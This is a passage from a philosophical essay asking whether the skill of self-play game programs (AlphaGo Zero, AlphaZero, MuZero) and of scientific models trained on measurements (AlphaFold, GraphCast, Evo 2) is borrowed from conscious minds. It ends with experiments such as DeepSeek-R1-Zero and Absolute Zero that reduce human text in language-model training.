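AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and trained for about three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won 100 games to 0.

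The score is spectacular, but it does not isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested the improvements to the architecture separately, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added around 600 more. (On this scale, a player who is 200 points ahead should win about 75% of games.)

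The network trained on human games is the better comparison because it had the same architecture as the self-play network. It learned from amateur games on an internet server, and the researchers then tested both networks on professional games from another collection. The human-trained network's top-ranked move matched the professional's in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-play network. Which network better predicted the winners of those games is less clear, since the human-trained network was better according to the paper's text but worse according to its table of errors. Yet the self-play program overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training, even though its network was worse at predicting human moves.

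However, the human-trained network only imitated human play, so this experiment compares imitation with self-play and does not show whether a few human games at the start would have helped. A comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed descriptions of positions. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. Evidently a program does not need human games to reach this level. It is uncertain whether starting from human games made Master weaker, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

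Schwitzgebel and Pober's hypotheticals, which vary human behaviour while keeping the world the same, have a different result for AlphaGo Zero than for a language model. If people had always played Go differently under the same rules, AlphaGo would have learned from different examples, but AlphaGo Zero's training would have been the same unless its designers had made different choices as a result. If the rules had been different, AlphaGo Zero's play would have changed too.

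### Other games, and unknown rules

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same settings for every game but trained a separate network for each. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 100 games of shogi against the champion program Elmo, it won 90 and lost 8. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go, by 60 games to 40.

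Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and evaluated them with features that human grandmasters had helped to design. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 a second, so its advantage was in choosing which continuations to explore, a skill it had learned from its own games.

AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out which position each move would produce. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns to predict the results of moves instead. MuZero learns three functions. The first turns what it observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third uses a state to suggest good actions and estimate the eventual outcome. The search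 runs entirely on these internal states. They don't have to depict the board, because training only requires them to give accurate predictions of rewards, good actions and outcomes.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. The same algorithm also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, outperforming the previous best method in 42 of them. MuZero planned without being given the rules, although the environment in which it practised enforced them and returned the results of its moves.

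### What the programs found without being shown

These programs rediscovered a good deal of what people know about the games, so their success seems related to human understanding and not just to tricks that happen to beat other programs. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero arrived at several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. But it learned much later than human players do about ladders, long chains of forced captures that are among the first things a beginner is taught.

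In chess, AlphaZero came to play each of the 12 most popular human openings frequently during self-play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a simple formula could recover human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. This worked for many concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. According to the technology site The Decoder, the researchers used about 100,000 human games for these tests. The values of the pieces appeared first, followed by a burst of basic opening knowledge, which the network refined over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

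This kind of test can show that a program contains information about a concept, but not that the program uses it, and people chose which concepts to look for. Still, the result weakens one argument for borrowing, which is that human text is the obvious source when a language model seems to have a human concept. AlphaZero had no such source, so any sufficiently good learner that studies the same problem can find at least some human concepts.

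In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that were new to people and could be taught to them. They illustrated each concept with chess puzzles and solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such puzzles before and after studying examples, and all four improved. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with so few players, practice might explain part of the improvement. If the result is right, conscious experts learned something about chess from a program that had taken no examples from them, which reverses the usual direction of borrowing.

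### Marcus on built-in structure

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argued that DeepMind exaggerated when it said its programs had started from a blank slate. He treats the abilities of any agent, living or artificial, as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

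AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its programmers built in a tree search, so it did not have to discover that looking ahead is useful. They also gave it the rules, convolutional layers that look for the same patterns all over the board, and a procedure that used Go's symmetry, since rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Most of the paper's 17 authors knew Go well, and one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. Marcus suspected that an earlier DeepMind program for Atari games, which had far less built in, would have failed at Go.

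The ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper support his point about the search. With the search, the fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. So more than 2,000 points of the final program's strength depended on a procedure that people had written.

Later systems worked without some of the things on Marcus's list. AlphaZero did not use symmetry, yet it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Marcus had also thought that a single system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. MuZero played both. It kept the tree search and the convolutional layers but did not use the games' rules to plan.

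People usually also write the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the weights. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine discovered one. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), an online summary of the work, the resulting rule, a version of DiscoRL, outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on sets of games that were not used to discover it. People still designed the process that searched for the rule, so the search itself had some built-in structure.

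Marcus is surely right that none of these systems was a blank slate. But he is arguing about how much built-in structure a learner needs, whereas the borrowing reply is about whether the learner's competence came from conscious minds. He stresses that animals also have a great deal built in. A baby ibex on a cliff is safer with some innate ability to climb than if it had to learn entirely by trial and error. We wouldn't say that the ibex had borrowed this ability from a conscious teacher, so built-in structure is not enough to make competence borrowed. Whether it is borrowed depends on where the structure came from and what it contains.

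### Narrow skill and strange gaps

These programs are also narrow, which is a more damaging weakness because intelligence requires breadth. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Marcus adds that a Go program might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size, or to try to lose. It could not answer a simple question about whether Black has more stones than White, while people can do all three things immediately.

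The learning algorithm is arguably general even if each trained network is not. It mastered three board games with almost the same settings, and MuZero added dozens of video games. But learning each game took an enormous amount of practice. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's chess training at about 44 million games in nine hours. If a process counts as intelligent because it can produce a specialist for each new problem after millions of trials, then natural selection is intelligent too, and no evidence from AI is needed to show that the origination claim is false. Defenders of the claim would reasonably reject that definition of intelligence.

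DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, tackled a wider range of tasks. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment and uses the model to improve its behaviour. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it found diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Finding diamonds takes a long series of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. However, the researchers rewarded the program for items it obtained along the way, so people had specified many of the steps. The program also learned Minecraft as a separate task, and this training did not enable it to discuss mining or play chess.

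DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. (Marcus's earlier paper uses the name AlphaStar for the Go programs as a group.) StarCraft players cannot see everything their opponents do and have a huge range of possible actions, so a program that starts by acting at random will seldom find a sensible plan. Human demonstrations may become necessary as tasks become more complicated, but AlphaStar's use of them does not show this, because engineers often use human data for convenience. In early 2016, the same reasoning would have wrongly suggested that a champion Go program needed human games.

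Even within one game, the skill can have large gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program that learns mainly by self-play. The attacker encourages KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo apparently doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attack worked even when KataGo's search examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it well enough to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

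KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, with limited success. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added examples from that attacker, but another retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. The added training may have narrowed the range of attacks that worked, but it did not remove the weakness. The researchers say human players can handle the positions easily.

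A program that can beat any human but doesn't notice when its stones are being encircled has learned something less general than its results suggest. This failure counts against the programs' intelligence, much as the car wash question counts against ChatGPT's, but it doesn't show that their skill was borrowed. It also doesn't show that KataGo fails because it lacks conscious experience, since the attacking program found the weakness by reinforcement learning and presumably lacks conscious experience too.

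### An account of what people supplied

The rules of Go are short enough to give in full.

> Black and White take turns, Black first, on a grid of 19 by 19 points. On each turn a player either passes or places a stone on an empty point. The player then removes any connected group of enemy stones that touches no empty point, then any such group of their own. No move may recreate an earlier board position. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each side scores the points its stones occupy plus the empty areas that only its stones border. White adds 7.5 points for moving second, and the higher score wins.

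The rules take up a little over 100 words. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3, an open language model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to its technical report. That training text is more than 200 billion times as long as the rules. Some of it came from earlier language models, but people wrote a vast amount of it.

That ratio makes AlphaGo Zero look more independent than it was, because a short design choice can take years to develop. The formula that guides the tree search fits on one line, but researchers introduced this kind of search for Go in 2006 and spent the next decade improving it. DeepMind took the network's architecture from the latest work on image recognition and used a separate optimisation procedure to tune the search. Researchers also contributed knowledge by testing designs and rejecting those that failed, but the finished program contains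 no record of the rejected designs.

The content of what people supplied matters more than its length. A human game record shows which move a skilled player chose in a particular position. A convolutional layer reflects only that a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, and a tree search reflects that it helps to consider the opponent's answers. Both are useful hints about the kind of problem Go is, but they contain no openings, tactics or judgement about who is ahead.

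| System | Human games used in training | Rules given to the search | Other help specific to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes, for the network that proposes moves | Yes | Hand-designed descriptions of positions |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Yes | Grid-shaped input, symmetries |
| AlphaZero | None | Yes | Formats for the board and the moves |
| MuZero | None | No | Input format, and an environment that enforces the rules |

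Conscious people also invented the games, but that does not make those people the source of the systems' skill. The borrowing reply concerns where the ability to solve problems comes from, not where the problems come from.

### Whether conscious design counts as borrowing

Someone who accepts all this can still object that conscious people designed the systems. As noted earlier, this objection would rule out every artefact as a test of the origination claim. The failure of AI systems to refute the claim would then not be evidence for it, because no ability they showed could count as a refutation.

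Other sciences do not treat design in this way. In 1953 the chemist Stanley Miller passed electric sparks through a mixture of gases and obtained amino acids, which are among the building blocks of life. His critics asked whether the early Earth's atmosphere had resembled his mixture. That was a good question, because it concerned whether the conditions he supplied could have occurred without him. They did not object that, because a conscious chemist had designed the apparatus, amino acids might form only with a chemist's help.

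The same question can be asked about AlphaZero. Its designers supplied a goal with clear feedback, a network that changes with experience, and a way of looking ahead. Nature also supplies goals and feedback, as when an animal looks for food. Natural selection has produced nervous systems that learn, and Marcus describes evolution as a way of building machinery that already contains prior knowledge. Some animals probably look ahead as well, though nobody knows whether any of them does so without having experiences. In this form, the designer objection is serious, but it leads back to the question about evolution that remained open after the discussion of crows and octopuses. AlphaZero cannot answer that question. It can show only that such a learner, once it exists, does not need conscious players to learn from.

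The objection can also be tested. If the programs played well mostly because of their designers' understanding of the games, they should get worse as the designers put less of it in. DeepMind removed human games, then the use of symmetry, then the rules from the search, and the programs remained as strong or became stronger. This evidence is not conclusive, because failed attempts to remove things may never have been published, as Marcus suspected, and DeepMind replaced what it removed with enormous amounts of computation. AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 specialised chips. But computation is not a conscious contribution to the play, even if conscious people paid for it.

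A defender of the origination claim therefore does better to rely on these programs' narrowness than on their design. Few people think AlphaZero is conscious, and its skill did not come from human demonstrations, so of the three conditions for a counterexample, the one it most clearly fails is intelligence. The defender can say that only broad intelligence has to originate in conscious minds, and that a machine that masters one board game at a time is no exception. None of these programs is a counterexample to that version of the claim. But the defender has to give up a stronger view that once seemed more natural, that nothing could play Go better than the human champions unless conscious players had first worked out how to play it well.

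## Scientific models trained on measurements

AlphaZero could generate its own training data because the rules of chess determine who has won. There are no comparable rules for checking a prediction of a protein's shape or tomorrow's temperature in Lima, so a system that predicts these things has to learn from measurements. Conscious people collect the measurements, but unlike skilled players whose games are used to train a chess program, they don't need to know how to solve the problem themselves. Barometer readings record what the air did, and the person who wrote them down may have had no idea what the weather would do next.

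Some training data are harder to classify. If radiologists mark which X-rays show a fracture, their marks are examples of the task a diagnostic program must learn. If the labels come from what surgeons later found in the bone, they mostly record the injury. The training data for models of proteins, weather and genomes lie at different points between these extremes.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains that researchers must purify the protein, often crystallize it, and then use a method such as X-ray crystallography to locate its atoms. They deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

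DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein chain's shape from its sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a contest to predict structures that experimenters had not yet published. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures then in the Protein Data Bank, and on the model's own predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

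AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the sequences of similar proteins from different organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fold unless the other changes as well. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close together in the fold. Natural selection, rather than any person, left this clue in the sequences by removing organisms whose proteins did not work.

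*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure in four steps.

1. It takes in the sequences and a written formula for any small molecule, together with alignments of related sequences.
2. A network builds a table describing how each pair of components relates, and refines the table through 48 blocks of processing.
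3. A second network starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure, guided by the table.
4. The program normally repeats this to produce 25 structures, and selects the one it rates as most likely to be accurate.

To train the second network, the researchers took known structures, displaced the atoms at random and adjusted the weights so that the network recovered the true positions. The network learns about local chemistry from small displacements and about overall shape from large ones. All the training structures dated from before October 2021.

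Abramson and colleagues tested a version of AlphaFold 3 with an earlier training cut-off on 428 newer structures of proteins bound to small molecules. It placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position far more often than Vina, a standard program based on physical principles, even though Vina used information from the solved structure. But on RNA, AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best contest entry that had help from human experts.

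Alignments matter less in AlphaFold 3 than in its predecessor. Only four small blocks process them, and later stages receive only the table of pairs. But AlphaFold 3 is still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Biohub's *ESMFold2* (2026) can work without an alignment, although adding one helps in difficult cases. It uses a protein language model trained, according to Biohub (2026), on about 2.8 billion sequences. The evolutionary information that AlphaFold 3 takes from alignments is therefore stored in the language model's weights.

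Such a model needs little experimental data. ByteDance's SeedFold learned from 180,540 experimental samples from the PDB, with the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3, and about 26 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025). On FoldBench, a set of newer structures chosen for having little similarity to the training data, it correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets in 53% of cases, against 48% for AlphaFold 3. It did worse than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins attach to DNA, with 73% against 79%. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company related to DeepMind, claimed in February 2026 to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with small molecules.

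People contributed a good deal to these models. They invented the instruments and chose which proteins to study, so the PDB covers some protein families far better than others. They also designed the networks. AlphaFold 2 had special components for the geometry of amino acids and penalties for chemically impossible structures. DeepMind removed most of these from AlphaFold 3, which was still more accurate. But *SeedFold* argues that a network without such built-in structure needs more data, and adds AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training set. Some of what AlphaFold 2's designers knew about geometry may therefore reach newer models through those predictions.

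The experimental structures also contain human judgement, because a crystallographer has to fit a model of the protein chain to the measurements. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes a common mistake in which the amino acids in the model are all offset by one or more places. Computer predictions can expose these errors, and when a prediction disagrees with the human-built model, the prediction often fits the experimental data better. A network can average out mistakes that vary from one crystallographer to another, though it would probably repeat a mistake they all made.

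### Weather

Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them, using equations that people derived from physics. DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, learned from past weather instead. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points on the globe, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding the prediction back in 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the records for 1979 to 2017.

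GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. The comparison is slightly biased toward GraphCast because hedged forecasts get better squared-error scores. If a storm might arrive in either of two places, a blurred storm across both scores better than a sharp one in the wrong place. GenCast, DeepMind's 2024 successor to GraphCast, produces a range of sharp forecasts instead and beat ECMWF's own range of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

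ECMWF began running its learned weather model, AIFS, as an operational service in February 2025, alongside its conventional model. ECMWF reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks.

The historical records used to train all three models come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, rather than directly from raw measurements. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites cover the atmosphere unevenly, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physics program. The program starts from an earlier estimate of the weather and forecasts a few hours ahead. Another procedure then adjusts the forecast to fit the observations, giving more weight to whichever of the two is likely to be more accurate.

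With a single temperature, the adjustment works like this. Suppose the program forecasts 10 °C and the thermometer reads 12 °C. If the typical squared error is 1 for the forecast and 3 for the thermometer, the best estimate is

10 + (1 / (1 + 3)) × (12 − 10) = 10.5 °C.

The thermometer's error is large here because one garden may not represent a whole grid cell, so the program gets three-quarters of the weight. Where there are no observations, the program supplies the entire estimate. A network that learns from ERA5 is therefore learning partly from a forecasting program that people wrote. It can still forecast better than that program, because observations correct the program's errors and the network learns from the corrected estimates. AIFS also depends on the physics program when it runs, because each forecast starts from a state that ECMWF estimated in much the same way.

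In 2024, Mihai Alexe and colleagues at ECMWF introduced GraphDOP, an experimental forecasting system that learned only from observations, such as satellite readings and station reports, and started its forecasts from observations too. They reported useful predictions up to five days ahead. So a network can acquire some forecasting skill without learning from a physics program that people wrote, although the models that outperformed conventional forecasts did learn from one.

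### Genomes

Evo 2 applies language-model pretraining to DNA. Garyk Brixi and colleagues at the Arc Institute in California and several other organisations released it in 2025. Its training data contained about 9 trillion nucleotides, the four kinds of chemical "letter" in DNA, from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The network can use up to a million preceding letters to predict the next one.

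The model assigns a probability to any stretch of DNA, and this gives a way to judge mutations. Researchers calculate

score = log P(altered sequence) − log P(original sequence).

A strongly negative score means that the altered version is unlike what evolution tends to preserve, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Brixi and colleagues tested this on the gene BRCA1, some variants of which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Other scientists had already made nearly 4,000 single-letter changes to the gene in cells and measured which ones stopped it working. Evo 2's scores separated the damaging changes from the harmless ones well, although nobody had trained it on such labels. Across many genes, Evo 2 did somewhat worse than the best specialised models on single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, but it did better than the other models on insertions and deletions in such DNA,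 which several of them cannot score.

Evo 2 can also write DNA. It produced sequences about as long as a small bacterial genome, and many of their genes resembled known ones, but that resemblance does not show that a cell could live on such a genome. Samuel King and colleagues ran a tougher test later in 2025. They further trained Evo 2 and its predecessor on one family of viruses that infect bacteria, then used the models to design complete viral genomes. The team tried about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers chose the virus family, filtered the designs and ran the experiments, but the models generated the sequences.

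Human choices also affected the original training data. The developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, as a safety precaution, and gave extra weight to DNA around genes. They also needed sequencing machines, and their network drew on years of work on language models. But the DNA letters are not anyone's attempt to predict the effects of a mutation. Conscious animals influence evolution by choosing mates, and farmers bred cattle and maize, but this can account for only a small part of a collection that includes so many bacteria.

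### Collecting data and authoring a solution

Machines can learn from the records of both chess masters and crystallographers. A chess master's record contains solutions to the task the machine will have to perform, which is choosing good moves. A crystallographer can measure how a protein folds without being able to predict the fold from its sequence. AlphaFold's experimental data depend on how proteins actually fold, so they would have been almost the same if every biochemist had held a false theory of folding but measured the same proteins just as carefully.

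| Model | What the training data record | Human solutions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Measured structures and the sequences of living things | No expert predictions from sequence, but some judgement in fitting atoms to measurements |
| GraphCast and AIFS | Past weather, as reconstructed in ERA5 | Short forecasts from a physics program |
| GraphDOP | Readings from satellites, stations and other instruments | None |
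| Evo 2 | DNA from many kinds of organism | None |

The borrowing reply depends on the claim that a system "owes its competence to conscious minds", which could mean either that people collected the data it was trained on or that they authored the solutions in that data. AlphaFold owes its competence to conscious people in the first sense, since it would not exist if they had not measured proteins. But a parent who takes a child to the beach also makes it possible for the child to learn how waves break, and we wouldn't say that the child borrowed this knowledge from the parent. The reply seemed strong for language models because human text already contains reasoning, explanation and answers. It can explain a model's competence in that way only if people authored solutions, and did not merely collect data.

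A defender could instead claim that intelligence needs conscious beings to collect the measurements. This has some plausibility for proteins. An animal can sense a fall in air pressure unaided, but no animal can perceive where the atoms in haemoglobin are. As far as anyone knows, only conscious beings have ever built the instruments that reveal them. AlphaFold depends on people more than AlphaZero does, because it cannot produce its own evidence. But the defender now needs a reason to think that an unconscious system could never collect the measurements, and the origins of human text do not provide one. The new claim also repeats the designer objection, with the builders of the instruments in place of the builders of the program.

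### Why nobody calls AlphaFold conscious

Anil Seth writes in his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that, as far as he knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold is conscious, though he considers it "rather similar to an LLM" in its inner workings. He uses this contrast to explain why people attribute consciousness to language models. Both kinds of system are neural networks running on silicon, but only language models talk, and people treat language as a sign of a mind.

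Hoel objects on The Intrinsic Perspective that people associate consciousness with general intelligence, and language models have much more general intelligence than AlphaFold, so there may be a good reason to treat the two differently. If Hoel is right, AlphaFold has the same drawback as AlphaGo, since it seems safely unconscious partly because its intelligence is so limited.

Popular agreement that AlphaFold isn't conscious is not proof. If AlphaFold and language models work in similar ways internally, anyone who thinks that the internal processing of language models makes them conscious should at least wonder whether AlphaFold is conscious too. Still, there is no particular reason to suspect that a program that predicts how atoms are arranged has experiences, and the same is true of the weather and genome models. All of these models are about as clearly unconscious as any capable AI system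 is.

### Intelligent systems or instruments

The strongest evidence that these models are intelligent is their performance on new cases. SeedFold and AlphaFold 3 do well on proteins unlike those they were trained on. Abramson and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold's progress on antibodies reflects some grasp of chemistry and physics, since sequence alignments contain little information about how an antibody fits its target. AlphaFold 3 also estimates its own errors, and its confidence generally tracks its accuracy. Evo 2 also has a little breadth, since the same training lets it assess mutations in many kinds of organism and write new sequences without separate labelled examples for each task.

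But an instrument can also handle new cases. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a brass machine that predicted tides by adding up regular cycles, whose sizes he had worked out from records of a harbour's past tides. It predicted tides well for dates outside those records, and nobody called it intelligent. An important difference is that Thomson knew from astronomy which cycles to include, whereas GraphCast had to find most of the useful patterns in the data. That makes GraphCast a far more impressive learner, but the trained model still only turns past readings into predictions of future ones, as the brass machine did.

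The models' mistakes also suggest that they have something narrower than understanding. Cereblon, a human protein, is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when certain drugs are attached, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. In the test with small molecules, 4.4% of its predictions contained a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the input specified the correct one. It also occasionally places whole chains on top of each other. AlphaFold 3 cannot respond to such mistakes by designing an experiment or trying another method. Biohub tells users of ESMFold2 to treat its outputs as hypotheses for people to test.

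Whether scientific models such as AlphaFold count as intelligent depends largely on the definition of intelligence. Seth's essay defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* adopts a similar definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AlphaFold does well on complexity but badly on flexibility and range. Seth also quotes Daniel Dennett's description of AI systems as "intelligent tools, not colleagues", which fits these models well if "intelligent" means highly skilled. If the word also implies breadth, "instruments" is a better description, because these models have only a little more breadth than a chess program.

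The skill of models trained on measurements matters for the borrowing reply because it shows that a network can become very good at a difficult scientific task without copying people who were already good at it. It doesn't refute the origination claim about broad intelligence, because the systems with the most breadth are still language models. These are also starting to do some of the specialised models' work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models matched or beat specialised ones on most of its protein tests, though they remained clearly weak at predicting complete structures. If that result is right, one system can discuss a protein, design a new one and change its approach when a user asks, but it learned to do so from a very large body of human writing.

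## Experiments that reduce or remove human text from language-model training

Researchers can remove human writing from a language model's training in stages, dropping first the worked solutions that developers usually add after pretraining, then the questions, and finally the pretraining text. The borrowing reply would not apply to a broadly capable model trained without any of these. But so far, the most broadly capable models have all kept the pretraining text.

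### No human reasoning examples after pretraining

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason at length without imitating worked solutions after pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped the usual imitation stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. They instructed it to write out its reasoning before answering. An automatic check rewarded correct answers and the right layout, but did not score the reasoning itself.

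The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared them using

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*),

where *r* is an attempt's reward and *A* is how strongly training should favour that attempt. Suppose four attempts earn 1 and twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so it can only learn from problems that it already solves occasionally.

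On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while doing so.

It may still have learned this habit from human text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore a significant amount of written-out reasoning. They think this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. They also found that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

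DeepSeek-R1-Zero was much less useful outside problems with checkable answers. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 83.3% after further training that included examples edited by people.

DeepSeek still supplied the questions, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one pretrained language model both invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever one is missing. For example, given a program that doubles numbers and the output 8, it must find the input 4. Software that runs Python programs checks the answer.

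The system rewards the model for inventing tasks that are difficult but possible. The reward for a task is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model always or never succeeds. A task it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

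After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on code, averaged 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics, up from 40.2. Similar models trained on human-written questions averaged at most 48.6. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the practice tasks were all about programs.

How much a model gained depended on its pretraining. The same procedure raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B only from 16.0 to 19.2, while a method that used human-written questions raised it to 20.5. Larger versions of the Qwen coding model gained more than smaller ones. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle therefore means no data after pretraining.

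Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of problem. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) introduces OPT-Zero, a model with 8 billion weights that invents and solves optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. It outperformed GLM-5, a general model with 744 billion weights, without training on examples labelled by experts. Training on a few problems with known best values improved it further. *LongZero* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning about long documents, which the model being trained writes.

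Training on invented questions does not guarantee continued progress. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in simulated environments, notes that an earlier system, R-Zero, reached a plateau. Another system, PasoDoble, kept improving beyond that point, but it did so by basing its questions on knowledge from pretraining data, the kind of text that this method was supposed to do without.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

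A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably produces solutions it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

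pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An invented example shows how training can raise a model's score on a single attempt but lower its score when it is allowed many. Before training, a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average for a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the original model would almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

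Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models, before this training, when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

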